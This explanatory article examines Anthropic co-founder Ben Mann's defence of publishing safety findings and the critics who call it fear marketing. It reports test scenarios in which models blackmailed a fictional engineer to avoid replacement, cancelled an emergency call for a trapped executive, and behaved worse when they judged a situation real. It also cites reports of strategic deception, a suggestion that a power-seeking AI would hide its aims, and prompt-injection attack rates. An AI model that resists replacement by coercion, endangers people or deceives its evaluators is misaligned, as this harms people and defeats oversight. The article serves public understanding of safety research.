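# Ben Mann on why Anthropic publishes troubling findings about its own models

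## The findings Anthropic published in 2025 and Mann's part in the company

In July 2025 the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky asked Ben Mann, a member of Anthropic's founding team, why the company publishes so many stories of its own models misbehaving. Rachitsky said that no other AI developer put out as many and that they make Anthropic look bad. He had in mind one model that tried to blackmail an engineer and another that ran a shop and lost money. The exchange appears in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), a transcript on AI analyst Alan D. Thompson's website.

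Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks with software tools. Part of its research is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. It also publishes safety findings, which are results about a model's harmful or unwanted behaviour, or about harm it could help someone do. Mann defended the practice as a way to inform lawmakers and other laboratories, while critics call it marketing by fear. Much of that dispute is about what Anthropic tested in 2025 and what it reported.

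Mann came to Anthropic from OpenAI, where he worked on GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. He told Rachitsky that he was one of the first authors on the GPT-3 paper, gave demonstrations that helped raise a billion dollars from Microsoft, and transferred the model to Microsoft's systems. He said he left because he and his colleagues felt that safety was not OpenAI's top priority. He has been part of Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). By his own count, he has held about fifteen jobs there, including running security for a time and starting the product team.

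At the time of the interview Mann was technical lead for product engineering and said he no longer did AI research, so he was defending the company's practice as a senior insider on the product side. In January 2026 Anthropic expanded Labs, its team for experimental products, and wrote in *Introducing Labs* that Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, would build there alongside Mann. The two now lead the team together. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its first public sale of shares does not include Mann among the seven founders who will control 50.1% of the shareholder vote, but a spokesperson said it was still fair to call him a co-founder.

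### The blackmail test in the Claude Opus 4 system card

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities, testing and known risks. The card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025, is about 120 pages long, and the blackmail result takes up less than a page.

The researchers gave Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The researchers also told Opus 4 in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

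Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue its case by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. To bring out the extreme behaviour, the researchers also designed the scenario so that such means could not improve the model's chances, and its only options were to accept its replacement or attempt blackmail.

Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails said that the new system shared Opus 4's values and was more capable. That figure was widely reported, but it applies only to this version of the scenario. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement did not share the model's values, though Anthropic gave no number. Earlier Claude models also attempted blackmail in a noticeable share of runs, but less often.

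The 84% rate comes from the version of the scenario in which Opus 4's successor shared its values and was more capable. Such a successor would presumably pursue the same goals at least as well, so a model that cared only about its goals would have little reason to resist. Opus 4 therefore had less reason to resort to blackmail in this version, which makes the rate more troubling than the number alone suggests. However, the scenario was built to produce blackmail, so the rate doesn't measure how often Opus 4 would do it in an ordinary office.

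Anthropic found no evidence of coherent hidden goals in Opus 4. It wrote that the self-preserving behaviour was hard to elicit and that the model reasoned about it openly. The company concluded that its concerns did not amount to a major new risk, but acknowledged that a more capable model, likely to work with more powerful tools, could increase risk somewhat.

Other passages in the card are at least as awkward for the company. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Opus 4. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic attributed most of the problem to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's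 new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a dataset out of training and that restoring it largely fixed the problem. But Anthropic also admitted that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. It used its own tests of similar scenarios to support its belief that the final Opus 4 behaved about as well as other deployed models.

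### Sixteen models in the same office

In June 2025 Anthropic followed up with a study called *Agentic Misalignment*, which extended the blackmail test to other companies' models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. The researchers tested 16 models in all. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model acting on its own with tools chooses to harm the organisation it works for, either to reach a goal or to avoid being replaced.

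In the first experiments, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The software developer Willison recounts in *Agentic Misalignment* that the model played an email oversight agent at an invented company called Summit Bridge and processed all of the company's messages. The messages showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair, and that the company was about to shut the model down and install one less in line with its values. In some experiments, the researchers also gave the model the explicit goal of serving American interests. VentureBeat quoted a message from one run in which Claude threatened to send details of the affair to Johnson's wife and the board unless he called off the wipe planned for 5 p.m.

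The researchers then ran the scenario on the other models. They also built a harsher one, in which the executive lies trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and the model can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Willison reproduces charts for both, and five models appear in each:

| Model | Developer | Attempted blackmail | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|---|
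| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | 94% |

Each rate comes from only 100 runs, so chance alone typically shifts a rate near 80% by about four points in either direction. The order of the last three models in the blackmail column is therefore not meaningful, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them and the top two. The second column ranks the models quite differently, which makes it hard to rank them by overall danger. Some models outside the table did far better on the second measure: Claude Sonnet 4 cancelled the call in 22% of runs, GPT-4.5 in 7%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none.

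The researchers tested the two pressures in the story separately, the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction, and found that either could lead to harmful behaviour by itself. VentureBeat reported that models still resorted to blackmail when they learned only that a better model with the same objectives would replace them. In another scenario, set at a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs. Explicit orders not to endanger people or use private affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%, according to VentureBeat.

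The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being evaluated. The difference suggests that models may behave worse outside the laboratory than in it, but this evidence is limited because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote. Whatever led it to write that the situation was real may also have made blackmail more likely.

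Anthropic attached several caveats to the findings. Its researchers wrote that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer more options. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that the researchers called the server-room scenario "extremely contrived". They also warned that putting so many telling details into a short prompt might have nudged the models towards using all of them. They knew of no case of agentic misalignment in real use, at Anthropic or elsewhere. Anthropic had already acknowledged the contrivance that critics later emphasised.

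Anthropic thus reported two blackmail rates for Opus 4, 84% in May and 96% in June, and press accounts have tended to conflate them. Nolan's June article described the system card's scenario and then gave the June rates as results from "the same test". The plots are nearly identical, but the experiments differ. For the 84% figure, the emails said the model's successor would share its values. The 96% figure comes from a setting in which the company was about to replace the model with one whose goals conflicted with its own. The higher June rate is consistent with the system card, which had already reported more blackmail when the replacement's values differed from Opus 4's. But the prompts and the fictional companies also changed, so the 12-point difference does not measure the effect of conflicting goals or show that Opus 4 grew worse between May and June.

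All these figures are for models on the market in the first half of 2025. Anthropic has since reported very different results for newer ones.

### The shop that lost money

Rachitsky's other example was Project Vend. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Willison's own *Project Vend* post quotes the instructions, which told the model to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) reports that staff had goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it had once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. These findings concerned competence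 more than malice. Publishing them made the product look silly, which counts against critics' descriptions of Anthropic's disclosures as uniformly frightening.

### What the headlines left out

The blackmail finding made a better news story than the tungsten one. Within a day of Opus 4's release, the business magazine Entrepreneur published *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try to Shut It Down* (Shibu, 2025). The article gave the 84% figure correctly and mentioned a test scenario, but its headline replaced the fictional engineer with the reader and presented a rate from one artificial set-up as a forecast. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, also left out that this happened in a test, though the article's opening sentence included this and added that the model did such things only "sometimes".

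Fortune's headline in May, about a model that threatened to reveal an engineer's affair, reads like a report of something that happened to a real person. Nolan's article explained nearly everything important: the company was fictional, the model had only two real options, and the testers had prompted it to think about long-term consequences. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also said the emails were fictional. It added that the model had tried less drastic steps first, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the scenario was designed to make such steps useless. The condition attached to the 84% got less attention, although PC Gamer noted that the rate was higher when the replacement had different values.

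The reporters mostly had the facts right, but the headlines left out the test and made a general claim about Claude. Two months later, Rachitsky also asked about a model blackmailing an engineer without mentioning the experiment. Mann replied that the story had blown up "in a weird way", with people concluding that Claude would blackmail them in real life, when the behaviour came from a very specific laboratory setting.

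## Mann's argument for publishing

In scattered answers during the July 2025 interview, Mann gave four reasons for publishing, all based on his view of how much could go wrong. He said legislators should know what harm models can do, and policymakers trust a company that brings them bad news. He also said it is safer to discover bad behaviour in a laboratory than in the world, and other developers need to know about the risks.

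### A small chance of a very large loss

Mann told Rachitsky that things were "overwhelmingly likely to go well" and put the chance of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or its future) or some other extremely bad outcome from AI at between 0 and 10%. The transcript in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* is machine-generated and garbles some names, but Podcasts Distilled's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment* (2025) gives the estimate in nearly the same words. To explain why such odds still worried him, Mann said that someone with a 1% chance of dying on their next flight would probably think twice about boarding.

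This reasoning relies on expected loss, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. Mann's wording also covers less severe outcomes, but if the bad outcome killed all eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of it would be an expected loss of 80 million lives. Research that cut the chance from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000 lives in expectation, so even a tiny reduction could justify a lot of work.

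Mann estimated that fewer than a thousand people worldwide worked on AI safety while the industry spent about $300 billion a year, or $300 million for each of them. In a field that small, one more person is likely to find something useful that nobody has done. He also thought it would probably be too late to align models after superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived, so waiting for clearer evidence could be risky.

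This argument holds only if the probability is not negligible and the work can lower it. Mann's range includes zero, at which the argument fails. He acknowledged that people are bad at forecasting events with less than a 10% chance, and that there are few precedents for this one. The 1% comes from the analogy and isn't his estimate.

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports safety work in general, not publishing in particular. For example, an airline that found a cracked engine part could replace it and tell nobody. Mann's case for publishing also depends on publication lowering the risk by more than it raises it. Large stakes make that question more important but don't settle it, because they increase both the potential benefits and the potential harms of publishing. If openness cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points through better laws but added 0.02 by giving someone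 a dangerous idea, the net result in the example above would be 800,000 more expected deaths.

The analogy is also awkward for an AI developer, because a passenger who learns of a 1% risk can stay at home. Taken literally, it is an argument against building the technology. It could support disclosure too, since most people exposed to the risks of AI did not choose them and have some claim to know how large they are. Mann did not make that argument, which would make the general public his most important audience.

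He came closer to giving a reason for publishing when he described three possible worlds, a framework he took from Anthropic's own writing. In the pessimistic world, alignment is practically impossible, and the company's job would be to prove that and get the world to slow down, which it could hardly do in private. In the optimistic world, alignment is easy and published failures matter much less. Mann thought the most likely world was in between, where the outcome depends on alignment research. In that world, publishing is useful if the people who receive the findings can act on them.

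### What legislators learn

Mann said that if models make bad things possible, "legislators should know what the risks are." His example was biological weapons. He said Anthropic had testified to Congress about how models could help someone make a new pandemic, and had measured this help against Google search. Such an experiment, called an uplift trial, compares how well people do with a model to how well they do with an older tool. Mann said the help was "somewhat significant" for models at ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which set safeguards according to a model's dangers.

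The comparison with Google makes this useful to a lawmaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people in 100 could complete a dangerous step using a search engine and 30 could do it using the model. The model's contribution is the extra ten, which is the part a law on AI could affect. Without the baseline, legislators would know only that a model can answer questions whose answers might also be in a library.

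The blackmail result has no such baseline. It shows how often Opus 4 chose blackmail after researchers had put it in a particular situation, but a legislator would also need to know how often similar situations occur. At a 96% rate, there would be about one blackmail attempt per thousand deployments if the situation arose in one deployment in a thousand, but only about one per million if it arose in one in a million. The Next Web (2026) made the same distinction when it discussed the 96% figure. Mann's claim about legislators therefore fits the bioweapons testimony better than the blackmail story Rachitsky had asked about.

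Legislators also need to know how uncertain a finding is. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's explanation that it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it had not established that it was. Mann described ASL-3 as "maybe a little bit risk of harm", while Axios reported that it meant "significantly higher risk". Both can be true, because Axios's phrase is relative and Mann's is absolute, but a senator who heard only one could easily get the wrong impression.

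Governments can learn a good deal about a model without a public report. Quartz reported that the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4 before its release, looking at catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. But a public report also reaches legislators without this access, who can quote it in a debate. Some details about bioweapons have to stay secret, so Mann's argument supports publishing how large the danger is without explaining how to make the weapons.

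### Why candour might earn trust

Mann accepted that in "a traditional mindset" the stories make Anthropic look bad. But he said policymakers "really appreciate this kind of thing". They feel they are getting "the straight talk" and can trust the company not to "paper things over".

The argument rests on a sound idea, that people tend to believe a statement more when it goes against the speaker's interest. An official who sees a company volunteer a damaging result may reasonably expect it to volunteer the next one, and may then trust its reassurances more. But this works only if the disclosure hurts the company, which Anthropic's critics dispute, and if the company isn't choosing which failures to reveal. Outsiders can't easily tell what it has left out. Anthropic's decision to print Apollo Research's advice against deploying the early version of Opus 4 is good evidence of candour, since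 few companies would choose to publicise that. Anthropic also released code with the June blackmail study, so outsiders can check some of the work.

Openness can also reduce trust, because people may disapprove of the conduct it reveals. Nine days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The standard no longer had to hold against employees with access to systems that process those weights. Anthropic recorded the change publicly. Mowshowitz welcomed the record and, in the same article, praised the company's safety reporting. But he thought the change was unjustified and badly timed, and he agreed with another commentator that it lowered trust. A policymaker could react in the same way.

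### Finding bad behaviour in the laboratory

Mann wanted Anthropic to have the best models so that it could "exercise them in laboratory settings, where it's safe". The alternative, he said, was to turn a blind eye and "let the bad thing happen in the wild". He had also discussed safety five weeks earlier on the No Priors episode *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* (2025). According to its description, Anthropic was racing to solve AI safety before it deployed agents that control computers. The chapter list has about eight minutes on safety, alignment research and the company's scaling policy.

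This is mainly an argument for testing, since a company could run every one of these experiments and keep the results to itself. Publishing the results helps when other people can use them to find or fix problems that the company would miss.

The argument also depends on laboratory behaviour having some bearing on behaviour elsewhere. Gideon Lewis-Kraus, a New Yorker writer who spent months inside Anthropic, gave a reason to doubt this in Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026). He had come to see models as role players, like actors who improvise from stage directions and pick up very small cues. A model that reads emails about an affair and an imminent shutdown may simply be continuing the story. This is another reason not to read the test's rates as forecasts. The result still matters because real users also give models roles and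 cues, sometimes by accident, and a safe model would refuse to blackmail anyone even when the role called for it.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded that July, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, suggested that an AI bent on taking over might do best to "do absolutely nothing" suspicious and wait while people gave it more and more power. Laboratory tests would then find no convincing evidence of the danger. If he is right, testing can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. Researchers would also have reason to study obvious failures, such as a model openly threatening an engineer, while they still occur.

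### Other developers and the comparison problem

Mann's remaining reason was that "we want other labs to be aware of the risks." This justifies publication only if rival models have similar faults and their developers learn something from the findings and are willing to act on it.

There is good evidence that models from different companies share faults. The June study found blackmail in models from several companies, and Mowshowitz gives another example from the week of Opus 4's release. Many people were angry that the model might alert the authorities if it had the right tools and believed its user was, say, faking data in a drug study. Others quickly got OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and xAI's Grok-3-mini to do much the same.

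It is more doubtful that AI developers are willing to act. Karnofsky told Wiblin that too many of the companies building AI did not want to slow down or did not believe in the risks, and that some might not care about them. A published experiment could persuade a developer who doesn't believe in the risks, but it will do little to sway one who doesn't care.

Karnofsky's version of the argument avoids this difficulty. He described three ways a leading AI company can reduce risk: make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, compete to be seen as responsible, or "just inform the world". The last means producing evidence about how models behave in tests and in use. It can succeed even if every rival ignores the findings, as long as someone else uses them. Karnofsky said he was not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president.

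He also argued that a company with the most powerful or most popular models is much better placed to provide such evidence. For the blackmail test this is only partly true, because Anthropic tested its competitors' models, and an independent group could have done the same. But only a developer can share an unfinished model with outsiders, as Anthropic did when it gave Apollo the early Opus 4.

A company that reports on itself can look worse than rivals that are no better. In the June blackmail rates that Willison reproduces, Claude Opus 4 scored 96% and the other four models averaged 83.5%. If each company had tested only its own model and only Anthropic had published, a reader who took the others' silence for a clean record would think Claude was 96 points worse than the other models. The true gap was 12.5 points on average, and one point against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Claude's apparent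 disadvantage would come from the missing reports, though Claude still had the highest rate of the five.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic launched Opus 4 with a full safety report while Google and OpenAI were facing criticism for late or missing ones.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, David Manheim compared the situation to only one car company publicly tracking the deaths and injuries its cars cause. That company would look "monstrously unsafe", he wrote, but it would also have the clearest incentive to bring the number down. The comparison explains why openness can be unfair to the open company, but a carmaker's casualties are real people, while the blackmail victims were fictional. A crash test at an extreme speed would be a closer match. A company that looks bad because it tracks harm could also improve its image by no longer tracking it.

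The comparison problem also complicates the "race to the top" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, often says he hopes for. As Lewis-Kraus explained on Fresh Air, the idea is that a company shows its systems are safer and the market then forces competitors to catch up. But customers can reward the safer company only if they can identify it. If they punish whoever publishes the most bad news, the market encourages developers to keep quiet. Anthropic's best answer was to run the same test on competitors' models too. Nolan's headlines for Fortune reflected the change, referring to Anthropic's new model in May and "leading AI models" in June.

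### The public and the press

Mann said much less about ordinary people than about legislators and other laboratories. He said the values of AI models should be a matter for "a society-wide conversation", but he gave this as his reason for publishing Claude's constitution, the list of principles Anthropic uses in training. At the end of the interview he urged listeners to "safety-pill" themselves, meaning learn to take AI risk seriously, and to spread the idea, but he didn't explain how a report of attempted blackmail would help them do it.

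An article in Fortune (2025), published five days after Opus 4's release, made that case for him, arguing that hiding problems found in testing would create mistrust and make the risks harder to deal with. It cited Stanford researchers who say the public needs transparency as much as policymakers do. But it said that fear-mongering headlines about an evil AI were not much use to anyone.

Mann's complaint about the coverage fits that second point, and it weakens the claim that publication informs the public. A reader who concluded that Claude blackmails its users had learned something false, and might have been better informed before reading the story. The accurate version was available in a system card, but few people will look for it there. Other laboratories are much better placed, because their researchers can read the original and rerun the experiment. Legislators fall somewhere between,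 since they may get a proper briefing but also read the headlines, as do their voters.

Mann, like reporters, blurred the line between laboratory findings and behavior in the wild. He told Rachitsky that Anthropic had "seen evidence in the wild" of models that only appear to be aligned, and ended the same sentence with "in our laboratory settings". The interview summary in Transcripts Wiki's *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI* (2025) mentions only the laboratory. A hurried reader would more easily confuse the two than a senior insider defending the research.

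A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later told Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers", in a quotation that Willison (2026) posted in March. The team member said the results had to be "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk before, which makes the coverage less surprising.

The researcher and Mann had the same audience in mind but expected publication to influence it differently. Mann spoke of giving policymakers facts and earning their trust, while the researcher wanted to make a neglected danger feel real. These aims are compatible up to a point, since a vivid example can correct the belief that such behaviour is impossible. But it doesn't show how likely the behaviour is, and people can easily repeat a story about an affair and a threat without mentioning the conditions. If Anthropic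 chose the scenario for its emotional force, the way the story "blew up in the news" was foreseeable, and the press isn't solely to blame.

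## The charge that the findings are marketing

Rachitsky also asked Mann about the common suspicion that Anthropic publishes alarming results to stand out, raise money and make headlines. Critics often mix this complaint with three others: that Anthropic frightens lawmakers into writing rules that suit it, that researchers design their tests to produce drama, and that the company's reputation for safety hides reckless conduct. Each complaint needs different evidence, and some of the critics want opposite things from Anthropic.

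### Why a dangerous product might sell

Companies don't usually advertise that their products could kill people. Naureckas (2026), writing for the media-criticism group FAIR, quotes Brian Phillips of The Ringer on how strange the tactic would look at the launch of a Ford pickup truck. Phillips says AI companies do it because "wildly overwrought claims" have driven the industry from the beginning, many of them about how destructive its products could be. Such claims make the products sound powerful, and therefore useful to a business.

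He was writing about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 but gave only to selected partners because it considered general release too dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "clearly incredible marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. Altman had his own product to sell, and he said in the same interview that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

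In a June 2026 op-ed for the New York Times, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, the computer scientist Cal Newport suggested that alarm could make the technology seem more powerful while the companies prepared to sell shares. It could also help them recruit engineers from Silicon Valley, where such fears were already common. In *Dear AI Companies*, a blog post about the op-ed, Newport argues that the companies should stop, and try to make everyone else stop, if they believe their products could cause catastrophe, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

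Anthropic holds that there is a third option. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage of Claude's constitution in which the company calls its work a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. This belief is convenient for an AI company, but a sincere person could hold it. Newport's dilemma is also mainly about building the technology. Once a company has decided to build it, keeping quiet about the danger would only leave everyone else worse informed. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Newport's post, recalling that fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business carried grave risks and worked hard to conceal them.

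The marketing explanation fits Mythos better than the blackmail test. Skill at finding security holes makes a model both dangerous and valuable, but a tendency to blackmail its employer is a defect. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reported that some people on social media thought the Opus 4 results would make users distrust both the model and Anthropic. Investors might still take scheming as a sign of intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that such stories are perhaps "the best advertising money can't buy", but gives no sales or investment figures to support this.

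### Fear as a route to favourable rules

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve one's own interests. In a post on 14 October 2025, quoted by Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging startups.

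The economic argument behind this is respectable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 40% for a startup earning $5 million. A large company could therefore welcome the law despite the cost, because smaller competitors would have to spend a far larger share of their revenue.

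Anthropic's record in California fits the charge poorly. Lansing notes that the company publicly opposed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. The heaviest duties in SB 53 fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares the startups Sacks was worried about. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, defended the company and that Amodei rebutted the charge. The argument was still going in August 2026, when Amodei posted a long defence of how Anthropic approaches regulation and talks about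 risk. Sacks had complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the agencies that license American drivers. Fortune (2026) pointed out in response that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

In October 2026, a year after Sacks's post, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated leaked to the press, and safety advocates accused the company of lobbying for rules that were too weak. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that advocates said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. The company's head of federal affairs said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that offering such a text as a starting point was "a very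 bad sign". He had praised the company's safety reporting in 2025, so he evidently judged its reports and its lobbying separately.

Both complaints could be true of a law that burdens small companies while protecting large ones. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode accuses AI executives of wanting such a law. The blackmail test did have a political purpose, since a member of Anthropic's alignment team said it was meant to give policymakers something visceral. But a company that wants lawmakers to take a danger seriously could support many kinds of law, including ones that would hurt Anthropic.

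### Tests built for drama

Quanta Magazine's essay also criticises the experiments themselves, starting with an older story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. In his version, GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a person online and pretended to be visually impaired. Transcripts show that researchers had told the model to hire someone, supplied it with an account, a false name and a credit card, and nudged it when it lost track. OpenAI's system card left out these prompts and interventions. Quanta corrected its own description of the researchers' role four days after publishing the essay.

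The essay's second case involves Anthropic. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server because it did not want to be shut down. Quanta compared this with transcripts in which Apollo Research told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters". Hinton said he had based his claim on a paragraph in Anthropic's Claude 4 system card.

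Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to a theory that often accompanies these stories, that any sufficiently intelligent agent with a goal will also try to survive and gather resources because it needs both to reach the goal. Mitchell replied that a person fetching a coffee doesn't first accumulate all the resources in the world. She called for rigorous research in place of what the essay calls "improv games". She also sees promise in open models from nonprofits that disclose their training data, which most companies keep secret. Researchers could then check whether a model's blackmail attempt resembled stories in its training data.

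The criticism is partly fair to make of the blackmail test, which Anthropic's researchers designed to bring out extreme behaviour. But Anthropic disclosed how it had set up the test, which OpenAI did not do with the captcha. Nobody told Opus 4 to blackmail anyone. In the June study, the threat of replacement could produce harmful behaviour even without a conflict over goals, so an instruction to pursue a goal no matter what can't explain all the results.

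Mitchell herself warned that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing". Whether a model really wants to survive is therefore less important for safety, and a contrived test can be useful even if it is poor evidence that the model has desires.

### Safety as a brand

On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says the company warns that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The signatories also say Anthropic uses safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*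 (2026) describes this as a disconnect between branding and conduct.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the nonprofit's supporting charges that Anthropic was pitching self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, had lobbied to weaken safety bills, and in February had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. The last charge is the most relevant to sincerity, because keeping a promise to stop while competitors continue requires a large sacrifice.

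The signatories include safety researchers who want AI development to stop and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Dan Hendrycks, the nonprofit's director, said they shared a fear of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The phrase "self-serving regulation" helps unite them, since an accelerationist can take it to mean too many rules and a safety campaigner too few. Sacks thought Anthropic exaggerated the danger, while the Center for AI Safety thinks the company isn't acting on it, so their complaints support each other less than they seem to.

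Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory, makes the strongest version of the safety camp's case. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, published under his username, So8res (2026), he admits he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one could build it more safely than others would. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. On this view, Anthropic's warnings can be true and still fall short, because disclosing a risk is much easier than giving up the race. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and also signed, goes further. Her *Anthropic delenda est* calls the company's work "safety washing" because it spreads the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it.

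Other critics think the talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "unsubstantiated claims of power" that distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself while paying too little attention to ordinary chatbot errors. People have also used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. Bender and Soares disagree about how powerful the technology is, but either could be right that Anthropic's reputation is better than its conduct.

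### Mann's reply and the computer-use example

In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, Mann told Rachitsky that Anthropic published such findings partly because it wanted other laboratories to know about the risks. He accepted that "there could be a narrative" about seeking attention, but said Anthropic would have better ways to get it if it didn't care about safety. His example was computer use, in which a model operates a computer itself. Anthropic had built a prototype for consumers but couldn't work out how to make it safe enough for people to trust, so it released a sample version only through its API, which developers use to build software on Claude. Mann said many companies were using this safely, for instance to test software automatically. He added that Anthropic could have told everyone to let Claude use their computer that day, and concluded that "from a hype standpoint, our actions show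 otherwise."

The example is good evidence that Anthropic did not maximise attention, but it does not show that attention played no part in what the company published. A company interested only in profit might also have delayed the consumer version, since a story about Claude emptying a customer's bank account would have been ruinous. Anthropic also announced the developer release prominently in October 2024. And Mann was describing restraint over a product, while Rachitsky had asked about research. A company that is cautious about launches could still dramatise its experiments.

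In August 2025, about five weeks after the interview came out, Anthropic began piloting a consumer version, a Chrome extension that let Claude act in a web browser, starting with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Claude asked permission before high-risk actions such as purchases, and Anthropic blocked it from some kinds of website, including financial services. The main danger was prompt injection, in which text hidden on a web page or in an email gives the model instructions that the user never wrote. Anthropic reported that its defences cut the success rate of such attacks in its tests from 23.6% to 11.2%. By the end of the year it had opened the extension to all paying subscribers.

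This history mostly supports Mann. Anthropic started with a small group of users and published an unflattering number. But about one test attack in nine still succeeded when the pilot began, so his safety standard evidently allowed considerable risk, at least with a limited group.

### Reading motive from behaviour

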